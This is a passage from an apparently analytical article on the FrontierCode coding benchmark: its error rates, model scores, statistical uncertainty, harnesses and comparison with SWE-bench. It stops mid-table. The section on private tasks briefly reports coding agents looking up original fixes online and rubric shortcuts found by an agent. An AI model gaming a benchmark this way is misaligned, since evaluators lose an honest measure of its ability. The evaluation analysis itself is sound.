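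Removing 81% of false positives can eliminate far fewer mistakes than removing 81% of all mistakes. Suppose an older grader makes 300 mistakes, accepting 100 wrong patches and rejecting 200 correct ones. Removing 81% of the false positives leaves 19 of them, so the total falls to 219, only a 27% reduction. Removing 81% of all the mistakes would leave 57.

Cognition probably measured the narrower version, which appears more often and includes the name of the benchmark used for comparison. That version is also easier to achieve, because a wrong patch can pass only if it meets every blocker that should have caught it, so adding blockers tends to reduce false positives. But each added blocker is another chance to reject a good patch by mistake. If a task has five blockers and the grader wrongly fails a good patch on each of them 5% of the time, independently, the patch meets all five with probability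 0.95⁵, or about 77%, and almost a quarter of good patches get a zero. The false negative rate therefore matters at least as much as the false positive rate for FrontierCode.

Lu and colleagues chart both error rates by benchmark but explain little about how they obtained them. They say they analysed agents' trajectories, the records of what agents did on each task, but not how many they used, which models produced them, or who decided whether a patch was really correct. If a language model decided, its mistakes would affect the error rates, and if the task authors did, they were partly checking their own rubrics.

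They also don't define the rate, which could be the share of wrong patches that the grader accepted or the share of all attempts that it wrongly accepted. The second definition would tend to make a hard benchmark look more accurate, because a grader that accepts only 10% of attempts can't wrongly accept more than 10%.

An audit from the previous month by Datacurve, the company behind the rival DeepSWE benchmark, gave more detail. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from its own benchmark and 30 from SWE-bench Pro. It ran ten model configurations three times on each task, for 900 attempts per benchmark, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. By that measure, SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. For DeepSWE,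 the figures were 0.3% and 1.1%.

If Cognition had found the same 8.5% for SWE-bench Pro, an 81% reduction would put FrontierCode at about 1.6%, a large improvement but still above the rate Datacurve reported for DeepSWE. The broader claim is harder to believe if the "other leading benchmarks" include DeepSWE, because FrontierCode would have to make about a fifth as many mistakes as DeepSWE's grader, which already made very few. Datacurve has its own interest in the comparison, and the two companies may have counted errors differently, so these figures don't show which benchmark is more accurate.

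Lu and colleagues conclude that FrontierCode provides "the most accurate ranking currently available". A low error rate isn't enough to support that, because even a few mistakes can change the order if they mostly affect one model. Readers would need each model's error rate to judge the ranking.

Outsiders can't work these out because Cognition kept the tasks private. Lu and colleagues say this was to keep the tasks out of models' training data, a reasonable concern after SWE-bench Verified leaked. They did publish an interactive version of the `LOG_WARNING` task, which shows how each model's patch did against the rubric, and they invited other companies to have their models evaluated.

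Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that no leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail that includes audit results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. In June, FrontierCode had a summary of an audit and the hidden requirements for one task. Keeping the tasks private made future leaks less likely, but did not show whether models had already seen the projects' own fixes, many of which may have been public for some time. Cognition published separate scores for three sets of tasks, but it had divided them by difficulty rather than by how reliable their grading was.

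## The scores published on 8 June 2026

Cognition reported results on three sets of tasks. Diamond contains the 50 hardest, Main adds the next 50 hardest, and Extended contains all 150. Claude Opus 4.8 led on all three, but its lead varied a lot between sets.

Lu and colleagues gave only eight scores in text and showed the rest in charts. Some of the missing figures are in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on how those models did in testing. It gives scores and pass rates for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on Diamond and Main, all at xhigh effort. Write-ups from the weeks after the launch add the Diamond scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mini, and GPT-5.5's Diamond pass rate of 7.2%.

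| Model | Diamond score | Diamond pass rate | Main score | Main pass rate | Extended score | Best effort setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 34.3% | 37.3% | 51.8% | xhigh on Diamond and Main |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.2% | – | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 7.2% | 25.5% at xhigh | 28.2% at xhigh | 44.7% at xhigh | Probably below xhigh on Diamond |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 4.6% | – | – | – | – | – |
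| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7% | – | – | – | – | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.8% | – | 16% | – | 37% | – |

The table groups the models by maker. A dash marks a result that Cognition did not publish as a number, and it published no numerical Extended pass rate for any of these models. The gaps are hard to fill now because Cognition's public leaderboard has switched to FrontierCode 2.0 and Epoch AI's 1.1 data does not include the June version.

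GPT-5.5's 44.7% is the least certain figure in the table. It comes from a reader's comment in a Hacker News thread that streamer45 started. The reader took it from one of Cognition's charts but didn't name the task set. The same comment lists Opus 4.8 at 49.9%, far above its results on Diamond and Main, so both figures are probably for Extended. They also appear to be scores, not pass rates.

Opus 4.7's score of 5.2% doesn't quite fit Cognition's summary. Lu and colleagues list Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then say the other models scored "even less", but Gemini scored only 4.7%. They may have been naming only the best model from each of the three large American companies. If the 5.2% figure is right, Anthropic more than doubled its Diamond score in the six weeks between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which it had described as a modest upgrade.

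According to readers of the charts, Cognition also tested a Sonnet model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a MiniMax model and its own SWE-1.6, which one reader said did terribly. Someone in streamer45's thread asked for results for DeepSeek and Xiaomi's MiMo. The Latent Space writer swyx, who had worked on the benchmark, replied that the launch had concentrated on frontier models. The reader answered that DeepSeek's larger model seemed at least as good as Kimi. Kimi K2.6 was the best open model that Cognition tested, but a stronger one may have been left out.

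### The settings behind the scores

According to swyx, Cognition ran the GPT models in Codex and the Opus models in Claude Code, which are their makers' own harnesses. He added that the team had seen models do better in other companies' harnesses. Cognition did not say which harness it used for Gemini or Kimi.

Cognition's announcement didn't name the effort level behind each model's best score. For Opus 4.8, the level can be inferred from the system card, where Anthropic's xhigh scores are identical to Cognition's best scores on both Diamond and Main. On Extended, the reader's 49.9% was for max effort and is below Opus's best of 51.8%, so the highest setting wasn't the best one there either.

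GPT-5.5 scored 5.7% on Diamond at xhigh, its top setting, and 6.3% at its best-scoring setting. Anthropic says it takes competitors' figures from published results, so the 5.7% is probably Cognition's own measurement. If so, GPT-5.5 did slightly better on the hardest tasks with less thinking.

Opus 4.8's lead on Diamond depended heavily on effort. A Hacker News commenter quoted scores of 8.2% for the model at low effort and 5.9% at medium, which are so low that they almost certainly refer to Diamond. That puts Opus 4.8 at medium effort slightly below GPT-5.5's best score. The drop from low to medium effort is odd and may be due to chance.

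### What 13.4% means

Opus 4.8's score of 13.4% on 50 tasks is equivalent to full credit on 6.7 of them. By the same calculation, GPT-5.5's score is equivalent to full credit on about 3.2 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's to 2.4 and Kimi K2.6's to 1.9. Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by the equivalent of about three and a half tasks.

Opus made five attempts at each Diamond task, or 250 in total, and about 36 of those attempts met every blocker. It might have passed seven tasks on every attempt and failed nearly all the others, or passed 36 different tasks once each. Cognition did not publish results for individual tasks, so the scores don't show which. The difference matters to developers because a model that reliably solves a few kinds of problem is easier to use than one that occasionally solves many kinds.

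Lu and colleagues describe the published scores as averages over five runs, and Anthropic calls the measure "mean@5", so the scores reflect how a model does on a typical attempt. On Hacker News, swyx called the measure "pass@5", which usually means the share of tasks a model solves at least once in five tries. The same scores would be much less impressive under that measure.

Opus led almost entirely because its patches met the blockers more often. At xhigh effort on Diamond, its pass rate was 14.5%, compared with 6.4% for GPT-5.5. Once a patch was good enough to merge by Cognition's criteria, the two models did similarly well on the remaining criteria. Opus's passing patches earned about 92% of the available credit on average, and GPT-5.5's earned about 89%.

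Figures of 13.5% and 13.8% for Opus 4.8 also circulated. Cognition's announcement and Anthropic's system card both give 13.4%.

A more serious error was to subtract the score from 100. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells an AI tool for submitting pull requests, concluded that maintainers would reject 86.6% of Opus 4.8's pull requests. Opus missed a blocker in 85.5% of its Diamond attempts. It lost the other 1.1 points on patches that passed but had faults a maintainer would tolerate.

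The numerical difference is small, but the claim is also wrong about which pull requests the figure covers. It applies only to the 50 hardest tasks. On Main, 62.7% of Opus's attempts failed, and on Extended at most 48.2% did, since the pass rate is never lower than the score. Maintainers also didn't reject these patches themselves, since software did the grading.

Opus's 51.8% on Extended covers hard tasks as well as easier ones, and the hard tasks account for most of the failures. Hyrax, however, took the score to mean that about half of Opus's work falls short "on the easier tasks".

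### The scores by thirds

Because the sets are nested, a strong or weak result on Diamond also affects the scores on Main and Extended. Separating the 150 tasks into three groups of 50 gives a clearer picture. Main is the average of the hardest and middle thirds, and Extended is the average of all three, so:

middle third = 2 × Main − Diamond

easiest third = 3 × Extended − 2 × Main

Opus 4.8's score works out to 55.2% on the middle third (2 × 34.3 − 13.4) and 86.8% on the easiest third (3 × 51.8 − 2 × 34.3).

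| | Hardest 50 tasks | Middle 50 | Easiest 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% | 55.2% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.5 at xhigh | 5.7% | 45.3% | about 83% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.8% | about 28% | about 79% |
| Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 | 7.7 points | 9.9 points | about 4 points |
| Opus 4.8's lead over Kimi K2.6 | 9.6 points | about 27 points | about 8 points |

The calculation assumes that the same effort setting was best for a model on every set. If it wasn't, the estimates for the middle and easiest thirds are too low. Suppose a model did best on Main at high effort but best on Diamond at medium. Its Diamond score at high effort must be lower than the published one, so the formula subtracts too much. The error is probably small, because using GPT-5.5's best Diamond score in place of its xhigh score would lower the estimate for its middle third by only 0.6 points.

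Rounding affects Kimi's figures more, because Cognition gave Kimi's Main and Extended scores as whole numbers. Kimi's true score could be from about 76% to 82% on the easiest third and from about 27% to 29% on the middle third. GPT-5.5's figure for the easiest third depends on the reader's 44.7% being an Extended score.

Over all 150 tasks, Opus earned the equivalent of full credit on about 22 more tasks than Kimi. Between 13 and 14 of those were in the middle third by difficulty, where one would expect a test to separate models best. Both models did well on the easiest tasks and badly on the hardest, which left less room for a difference there.

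Lu and colleagues describe "a large gap between open-source models and the frontier". The middle third supports this for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which scored 27 and 17 points more than Kimi. The Diamond results support it less well, because Kimi was less than a point behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model, and only 2.5 points behind GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 ranked first on Diamond, and most of its lead over Kimi was also a lead over every other model.

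GPT-5.5 was closer to Opus throughout, and the middle third accounts for a little under half of the difference between them. The pass rates give a similar result and require no assumption about effort, because Anthropic reports both models at xhigh. On the middle third, Opus passed about 60% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 50%.

Opus's lead over Kimi depends heavily on the task set. Opus's score was 3.5 times Kimi's on the hardest third of tasks, about twice Kimi's on the middle third and 1.1 times Kimi's on the easiest. A team that mostly gives its agent work like the easiest 50 tasks would see much less benefit from switching to Opus than the Diamond chart suggests.

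The meaning of the Diamond scores also depends on how Cognition decided which tasks were hardest. Latent Space reports that FrontierCode took its name and inspiration from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark whose hardest tier was designed to be too difficult for the best models. Lu and colleagues don't explain how they ranked the tasks. If they ranked them by how often models failed, the low Diamond scores are partly a result of that selection, and Opus's 13.4% is weak evidence of how often it would succeed on work that a person considers hard.

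### Tokens and cost

Lu and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 used up to four times fewer tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) than Opus 4.8. They say that GPT-5.5 offers the better trade-off between cost and intelligence.

If Opus used a full four times as many tokens as GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 would have scored nearly twice as much per token on Diamond, where Opus had about double the score. On Main, where the scores were closer, GPT-5.5 would have scored about three times as much per token.

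According to the reader's figures from the chart, GPT-5.5 at xhigh scored 44.7% with 21,000 tokens per task, and Opus 4.8 at max scored 49.9% with 75,000. Dividing tokens by score gives about 47,000 tokens per task's worth of full credit for GPT-5.5 and about 150,000 for Opus. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Opus because max was not its best setting. Another setting scored 51.8%, probably with fewer tokens.

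Token counts don't convert directly into money. Companies charge different prices per token, and their models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. One commenter in streamer45's thread complained that Anthropic had considerably changed how its models divide text with Opus 4.7. An agent also rereads much of the same text at every step, and companies charge less for text they have stored from an earlier step. In its cost calculations for FrontierCode, Anthropic counts stored text at a tenth of the normal input price and the model's thinking at the full output price.

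Opus's higher pass rates would also save reviewers time. At the Diamond pass rates in the table, a maintainer would have to read about 14 patches from GPT-5.5 to find one that met every blocker, compared with about seven from Opus. On Main, with both models at xhigh, the figures are about 3.5 for GPT-5.5 and 2.7 for Opus. If a skilled person reviews every patch, the time saved on the hardest tasks could easily be worth more than the cost of Opus's extra tokens. The case for Opus is weaker on ordinary tasks, where GPT-5.5 passes nearly as often.

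The reader who quoted the token figures suggested using the savings to run GPT-5.5 four times for every run of Opus. With a pass rate of 7.2%, the chance of at least one success in four tries would be at most 1 − (1 − 0.072)⁴, or about 26%, well above Opus's 14.5% for a single try. GPT-5.5 would reach that maximum only if it were equally likely to pass every task. If it passes a few tasks regularly and the rest never, extra attempts add almost nothing. Cognition ran every model five times, so it has the data to check how GPT-5.5's passes are spread across tasks, but it published only the averages. Someone, or some program, would also have to recognise the good patch among the four.

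### Older models on the easiest third

The strongest models of June 2026 passed most of the easiest tasks, so these tasks are little help in ranking those models, but they do show how quickly models reached that level. Cognition ran older models on them and found that the pass rate of Anthropic's Opus models had risen from 41% to 74% within four months, or from about 20 of the 50 tasks per run to 37.

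Latent Space places the jump in the run-up to December 2025 and says it made handing whole jobs to coding agents practical. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November, so the run probably compared those two. Opus 4.8 scored about 87% on the same tasks, which means its pass rate was at least that high. The improvement after November was smaller, but there was also much less left to gain.

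METR's data had been used to argue that models had stopped getting better at writing mergeable code. Critics had objected that the data ended just before a jump in quality with Opus 4.5, and Cognition's run supports that objection.

Part of the rise could come from memorised fixes. Many of the tasks come from public projects, and a newer model's training data is more likely to include the real fix. Cognition hasn't reported checking for this in the historical run. However, a model would need to have memorised many fixes to gain 33 points this way, especially since most of the reference solutions differ from the code that the projects merged.

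Scores on Diamond, the hardest third, would have shown almost none of this progress. Even in June 2026, every model in the table except Opus 4.8 scored below 7% there, so a model could improve greatly on everyday work while its Diamond score barely changed. On Hacker News, swyx predicted that models would pass 80% on Main in less than a year and hoped that Diamond would last a bit longer.

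## How certain the June order was

A reader on Hacker News asked why Cognition's charts had no error bars when Diamond has only 50 tasks. The Latent Space writer swyx replied that reasonable confidence intervals would need 50 or more runs, which he hadn't seen other companies do. Outsiders can't calculate the exact error without results for each task, but they can work out how large it could be.

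### The largest possible error

Another 50 tasks of the same kind would have given each model a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical size of that chance difference. Because a model's result on each task lies between 0 and 1, the standard error has a maximum:

largest standard error = √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of tasks)

The error reaches this maximum if a model gets full credit in all five runs on some tasks and no credit in any run on the rest. On Diamond, the maximum is √(0.134 × 0.866 ÷ 50) = 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points, for Opus 4.8 and 3.4 points for GPT-5.5. If the two errors are independent, the error in the gap between the models is √(4.8² + 3.4²), or 5.9 points.

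Opus led by 7.1 points, which is 1.2 of these standard errors. Researchers usually want about two before they treat a difference as real. With an error this large, two equally good models would score at least 7.1 points apart nearly one time in four.

| Comparison | Set | Gap in points | Largest standard error | Gap ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 over GPT-5.5 | Diamond | 7.1 | 5.9 | 1.2 |
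| Opus 4.8 over Gemini 3.1 Pro | Diamond | 8.7 | 5.7 | 1.5 |
| Opus 4.8 over Kimi K2.6 | Diamond | 9.6 | 5.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.5 over Gemini 3.1 Pro | Diamond | 1.6 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro over Kimi K2.6 | Diamond | 0.9 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| Opus 4.8 over GPT-5.5, both at xhigh | Main | 8.8 | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| Opus 4.8 over Kimi K2.6 | Main | 18.3 | 6.0 | 3.1 |

Opus's lead over Kimi on Main is about three standard errors even in the worst case, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The models in second, third and fourth place on Diamond are nearly tied. GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap model, scored only 0.1 points less than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

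The worst case probably understates how certain Opus's first place was. If every Diamond task were equally hard for a given model, luck in individual runs would be the only source of error. Five runs per task would then divide the largest error by √5, to 2.6 points, and Opus's lead would be 2.7 standard errors. The true figure lies between this and the worst case. Opus made the same mistake consistently on the `LOG_WARNING` task, so on at least some tasks, nearly all of a model's runs seem to succeed or nearly all fail.

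The 2.6 points are also the most that luck in the runs could contribute if Cognition repeated the test on the same 50 tasks, so Opus would very probably beat GPT-5.5 on them again. A win on 50 new tasks is less certain. Opus led in all three groups of 50 tasks (hardest, middle and easiest), but this adds only a little support, because one or the other of two equally good models would lead in all three about one time in four.

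### Comparing the models task by task

The calculation above doesn't account for both models attempting the same tasks. A hard set of tasks lowers both scores, so some of the error in each score cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A paired analysis accounts for this by measuring how much the difference between the models' scores varies from task to task.

Suppose each model either solved a task in every run or never solved it. Opus would then have solved about 6.7 tasks and GPT-5.5 about 3.2. The published averages don't show how many of these tasks were the same, and the standard error of the gap between the two scores depends on that overlap. If Opus solved everything that GPT-5.5 did, the standard error falls to 3.6 points and the lead is about two standard errors. If they solved completely different tasks, the standard error rises to 6.2 points.

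Even the favourable case would be weaker evidence than it seems, because Opus's whole lead would come from three or four tasks that only it solved. If the two models were equally good, four tasks that only one of them solved would all go to the same model one time in eight.

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that anyone comparing models publish the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlation between the models' scores. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), later work by Wang found that paired analysis can be several times more powerful than an unpaired comparison. Cognition has the data for a paired analysis, and could publish each model's score on "task 1", "task 2" and so on without revealing anything about the tasks.

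### Why more runs don't replace more tasks

Repeating a task shows how reliably a model solves that task, but not how it would do on others. If half of the variation in Opus's Diamond results came from differences between tasks and half from luck in individual runs, the standard error would be as follows.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error of Opus's score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 4.8 points |
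| 50 | 5 | 3.7 points |
| 50 | Unlimited | 3.4 points |
| 100 | 5 | 2.6 points |

Going from five runs to the 50 that swyx mentioned would therefore help very little in this example. Doubling the number of tasks would help much more.

Opus's 250 Diamond attempts covered 50 tasks, with five runs each, so it would also be a mistake to treat them as 250 separate tasks. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluation results, warns that standard errors that account for repeated attempts at the same item can be more than three times the usual ones. With five runs per task, they can be at most √5 times as large, or about 2.2 times.

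When colleagues were unimpressed by the 50 tasks, swyx reminded them that each task had 20 to 40 grading criteria. Those criteria make the assessment of each patch more detailed, but they don't amount to 1,000 or more independent observations. All the criteria for a task apply to the same patch, and one misunderstanding often makes the patch fail several of them.

### Uneven effort curves

Opus's reported Diamond score fell from 8.2% at low effort to 5.9% at medium, so it did not rise steadily with extra thinking. A developer who builds software with AI noticed in their newsletter, Critical Insights, that Opus also did slightly worse at max than at xhigh. GPT-5.5 scored around 5% to 6% at every setting.

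The score drops 2.3 points from low to medium, or about one task. Chance variation between runs could give that difference a standard error of up to 2.3 points, so the drop may be due to chance. There is also no obvious reason why a little more thinking would make the model worse at coding.

The drop from xhigh to max could have a real cause. Critical Insights suggests the model sometimes reaches a right answer and then abandons it after more reasoning. The model could also run out of time, since Anthropic says FrontierCode gives agents no information about timeouts. Lu and colleagues don't report how many attempts timed out. Opus's drop at max on Extended is also small enough to be chance, and Extended includes the Diamond tasks.

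Effort clearly can affect scores on these tasks. Critical Insights reports that Claude Fable 5, a stronger Anthropic model, scored about 11.5% on Diamond at low effort and 31% at max, far too large a gap to be chance. Opus's 7.5-point rise from medium to xhigh is also much larger than its drop from low to medium. The curves suggest that differences of two or three points between settings are unreliable, and differences of that size between models call for the same caution.

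### Reporting each model's best setting

Lu and colleagues published each model's score at the effort setting where it scored highest. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, because a setting can come first partly by luck. A model with more settings has more chances of getting a lucky score.

If all of a model's settings are equally good, the best score from two settings will exceed the true score by about 0.56 standard errors on average, and the best from five by about 1.16. Random variation between runs gives Opus's Diamond score a standard error of at most 2.2 points, so choosing the best of five equal settings could raise its score by as much as 2.5 points on average, while a model with only one setting would gain nothing.

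One reader asked about this problem. swyx replied that he had charted the data internally and was satisfied that the method didn't meaningfully bias the ranks. He summed up his answer as "trust me bro" and agreed that the team could have done more runs. He also pointed out that Cognition had charted the results at each effort level, with tokens, cost and number of steps, so readers didn't have to rely on the best setting.

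Choosing each model's best setting probably didn't put Opus ahead of GPT-5.5. Only xhigh and max seem to have been close contenders for Opus's best score, which limits the expected boost to about 1.2 points. GPT-5.5's five settings all scored close together, so choosing the best could have raised its score by as much as 1.8 points. With both models at xhigh, Opus's lead grows from 7.1 to 7.7 points.

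Kimi may have had fewer settings, in which case the method favoured Opus. But even if Opus gained the full 2.5 points on Main and Kimi gained nothing, Opus would still lead by almost 16.

A simple remedy would be to use two of the five runs to choose a setting and report the average of the other three. Luck in the first two runs would then not raise the published score. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, a page on a benchmark of engineering tasks that can take up to 20 hours, describes the simpler rule of running every model at maximum effort. That removes the choice, but Opus 4.8 would then have run at a setting that appears slightly worse than its best.

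### The unnamed harnesses

Readers learned from swyx's comments, not the announcement, that Cognition had run GPT and Opus in their makers' own harnesses. One reader asked what the equivalent was for MiniMax, which had released no harness of its own, and got no answer in the thread.

This makes it hard to tell how much of a score comes from the model. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the researchers who run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard describe using their own harness to test how well Opus 4.5 could reproduce scientific results. Nicholas Carlini then told them that the model did drastically better with a harness using Claude Code, especially after he had fixed some grading errors, and they confirmed his finding.

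The harness's effect can also be tiny. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, changing the harness affected GPT-5.5's score less than changing who ran the test. Anthropic lists the model at 83.4% in Codex. It scored 83% when Anthropic ran it in mini-SWE-agent, a simple open harness, and 81% when the benchmark's maintainer used the same harness and effort level.

The best defence of Cognition's choice is that developers mostly use these models in the makers' own products, so testing them there is realistic. swyx also doubted that the makers' harnesses give a large advantage. He said the makers tell customers which tools suit their models, so a company like Cognition can build a harness that works about as well.

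On this view, the June ranking compares combinations of model and harness, such as Opus in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. Readers didn't know which harness Gemini and Kimi ran in. The ranking is useful to someone choosing between Claude Code and Codex, but less useful to someone who plans to run both models in a third harness. FrontierSWE and CAIS instead ran models from different companies in a common harness.

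### Private tasks

Cognition kept the tasks private, so nobody outside the company could rerun them or check the grading. Privacy also protects only partly against leaks. According to Anthropic, the tasks derive from real pull requests in public projects, such as fixing websocket bugs in aiohttp, a Python networking library, and extending a tool's rules for checking JSON schemas. The projects' own solutions may therefore be online, even though the task wording and rubrics are not.

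An agent with internet access might also look up such a solution while working on the task, as CAIS found on SWE-bench Pro. Lu and colleagues don't say whether agents had internet access in June or whether anyone checked for such lookups. In the summer revision, Cognition gave a zero to runs it flagged for unfair internet use.

An agent that found the original fix wouldn't be guaranteed a high score. Most of the reference solutions differ from the code that the projects merged, and the agent would still have to satisfy a rubric it couldn't see. The low Diamond scores also suggest that successful copying was rare on the hardest tasks. But the gap between Opus and GPT-5.5 on Diamond equals only three and a half tasks, so a few copied fixes could change it substantially. No published evidence shows that either model gained more from copying than the other.

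To test a closed model, Cognition also has to send its private tasks to servers run by or for the model's maker. This couldn't affect the training of models that already existed in June, but it could affect their successors, depending on how the companies handle the data.

It was unclear whether Cognition would release the tasks. Lu and colleagues wrote that they had no current plans to do so, but swyx answered "yep" when a reader asked whether Cognition would. He also hoped an outside evaluation company would run the benchmark. That would resolve many of the doubts about reproducibility without making the tasks public.

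### Missing models

Gemini 3.5 Flash and recent Qwen models from Alibaba were missing from the June results. Adding a model could change the other models' ranks but wouldn't change their scores.

Google could have placed higher if the results had included Gemini 3.5 Flash. Anthropic's June system card lists results for both 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro on four tests, and 3.5 Flash did better on all of them. On OSWorld-Verified, which tests computer use, it scored 78.4%, against 76.2% for 3.1 Pro. None of the four tests measures mergeable code, so they are only a rough guide. But 3.1 Pro was just 1.6 points behind GPT-5.5 on Diamond, so a slightly better Google model could have taken second place.

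3.5 Flash was less likely to take first place from Opus, since Opus beat it on three of the same four tests. The exception was Blueprint-Bench 2, where 3.5 Flash scored 33.6% and Opus 14.5%.

Kimi's title as the best open model is less certain, because Cognition had tested only a few open models. Readers asked about two others, GLM 5.1 and MiniMax M3. Latent Space's launch-day newsletter reported that M3 had scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which would make it the top open model on that index once MiniMax released its weights. A launch can't include every recent model, and swyx said an outside evaluator would be better placed to test a wide range.

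### Cognition's interests

Cognition had a commercial interest in several of the models it ranked, including its own SWE-1.6, which it might have wanted to look good. But SWE-1.6 reportedly did terribly, and one reader took this as a sign that the benchmark was honest. The result is good evidence that Cognition didn't tilt the test towards its own model, but it isn't much evidence of how fairly Cognition treated the others.

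When Cognition posted Claude Sonnet 5's FrontierCode scores on 30 June, it linked to an announcement that the model was now available in Devin. A high score for an Anthropic model can therefore help Cognition sell Devin. But Devin doesn't depend on a single supplier, so a strong result for an OpenAI model could help in the same way. Lu and colleagues also wrote that GPT-5.5 offered a better balance of cost and intelligence than the first-place model, which makes it less likely that they were trying to promote Anthropic.

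Devin could also have introduced a less deliberate bias. Cognition used it to look for ways to cheat the rubrics, and then tightened them. If Devin was running on a Claude model, it would have found the shortcuts that Claude tends to take, and the stricter rubrics would have been harder on Opus than on GPT-5.5. A GPT model would have had the reverse effect. Lu and colleagues don't say which model Devin used. According to swyx, the team also had to adapt tasks and prompts written for Devin's systems so that other agents could attempt them, and any leftover assumptions might suit some harnesses better than others.

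Low scores for every model could be useful to Cognition too, because they draw attention to a new benchmark and to the company's expertise in judging code. swyx hoped to find funding for a private version built from business customers' problems. Cognition therefore has a reason to make the tasks hard, but no obvious reason to rank one company's model above another's.

The evidence for deliberate favouritism is therefore weak, and the small number of tasks is a stronger reason to doubt the order. On 30 June, three weeks after the launch, Cognition warned that the relative rankings "may change slightly with coming adjustments to FrontierCode".

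## The June order beside the SWE-bench standings

Diamond has only 50 tasks, so the June order needs support from other tests. SWE-bench is an obvious one to check because Cognition didn't help make it. By early June, all five main models had published scores on SWE-bench Pro, and all except GPT-5.5 had them on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | FrontierCode Diamond | Source of the SWE-bench scores |
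|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% | 13.4% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | 64.3% | 5.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 58.6% | 6.3% | OpenAI |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.2% | 58.6% | 3.8% | Moonshot AI |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 54.2% | 4.7% | Google |

Cognition ran every model on FrontierCode, but the SWE-bench scores come from the models' makers, who used different setups. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 reports the average of five trials at max effort, and takes rivals' figures from their own reports or from leaderboards. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort. The launch post for Kimi K2.6 reports the average of ten runs in a harness that Moonshot adapted from SWE-agent and that includes a command line and a few file-editing tools.

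An outside tester can get a different result from the model's developer. The Decoder's *Google releases Gemini 3.1 Pro with improved reasoning capabilities* reported the 80.6% on Verified from Google's launch of the model, but Epoch AI lists it at 76%. That difference is bigger than the gap between the two Opus models on Verified, or between Gemini and Kimi.

### Where the order changes

Opus 4.8 came first on all three tests, and GPT-5.5 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on both Pro and Diamond. Of the ten possible pairs among the five models, seven are in the same order on Pro and Diamond, two are reversed, and one, GPT-5.5 and Kimi, is tied on Pro.

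Two pairs of models switch order between Pro and Diamond. Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5 by 5.7 points on Pro but trailed it by 1.1 on Diamond, and Kimi beat Gemini by 4.4 points on Pro but trailed it by 0.9 on Diamond. Each Diamond difference equals about half a task, so chance could easily explain both reversals. The Pro differences are statistically firmer because Pro has 731 public tasks, though the scores come from different companies' set-ups.

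The four models with SWE-bench Verified scores rank in the same order there as on Diamond. This is weak support, since Gemini leads Kimi by only 0.4 points on Verified, or two tasks out of 500.

The benchmarks differ more substantially on GPT-5.5 and Kimi, which tied on SWE-bench Pro but scored 25.5% and 16% on FrontierCode Main. That gap is at least 1.7 standard errors and is probably real. A reader who saw only Moonshot's Pro comparison could think that open models had caught up with the best closed ones, because Kimi also beat GPT-5.4 (57.7%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (53.4%) there.

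Kimi may write working code that maintainers wouldn't accept. It may also benefit more from Pro's detailed instructions, or have done better in Moonshot's harness than in the one Cognition used. Cognition could narrow down the explanations by publishing which blockers Kimi missed.

### How the gaps compare

Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 was larger on Pro when measured in points (10.6, compared with 7.1 on Diamond), but larger on Diamond when measured as a ratio (2.1 times GPT-5.5's score, compared with 1.18 times on Pro). The same gap in points produces a larger ratio when scores are low. Even a perfect score on Pro would have been only 1.7 times GPT-5.5's.

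Odds are a fairer way to compare high scores with low ones, because they count both successes and failures:

odds = score ÷ (100 − score)

On Pro, the odds are 69.2 ÷ 30.8, or 2.25, for Opus and 58.6 ÷ 41.4, or 1.42, for GPT-5.5, a ratio of 1.6. On Diamond, they are 0.155 and 0.067, a ratio of 2.3. Opus's lead is still larger on Diamond by this measure, but the difference between the two benchmarks is smaller than with the score ratios, which are 1.18 on Pro and 2.1 on Diamond.

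If Opus had the same advantage in odds on Diamond as on Pro, it would have scored about 9.6%. Low scores alone would therefore raise the ratio of its score to GPT-5.5's from 1.18 to about 1.5. Its actual score was 3.8 points higher, a difference of about two tasks. The standard error of the gap between the two models could be as large as 5.9 points, so that difference may be luck.

The same calculation for the other models and sets gives the following odds ratios.

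| Opus 4.8's odds divided by those of | Verified | Pro | Extended | Main | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.1 | 1.2 | – | – | 2.8 |
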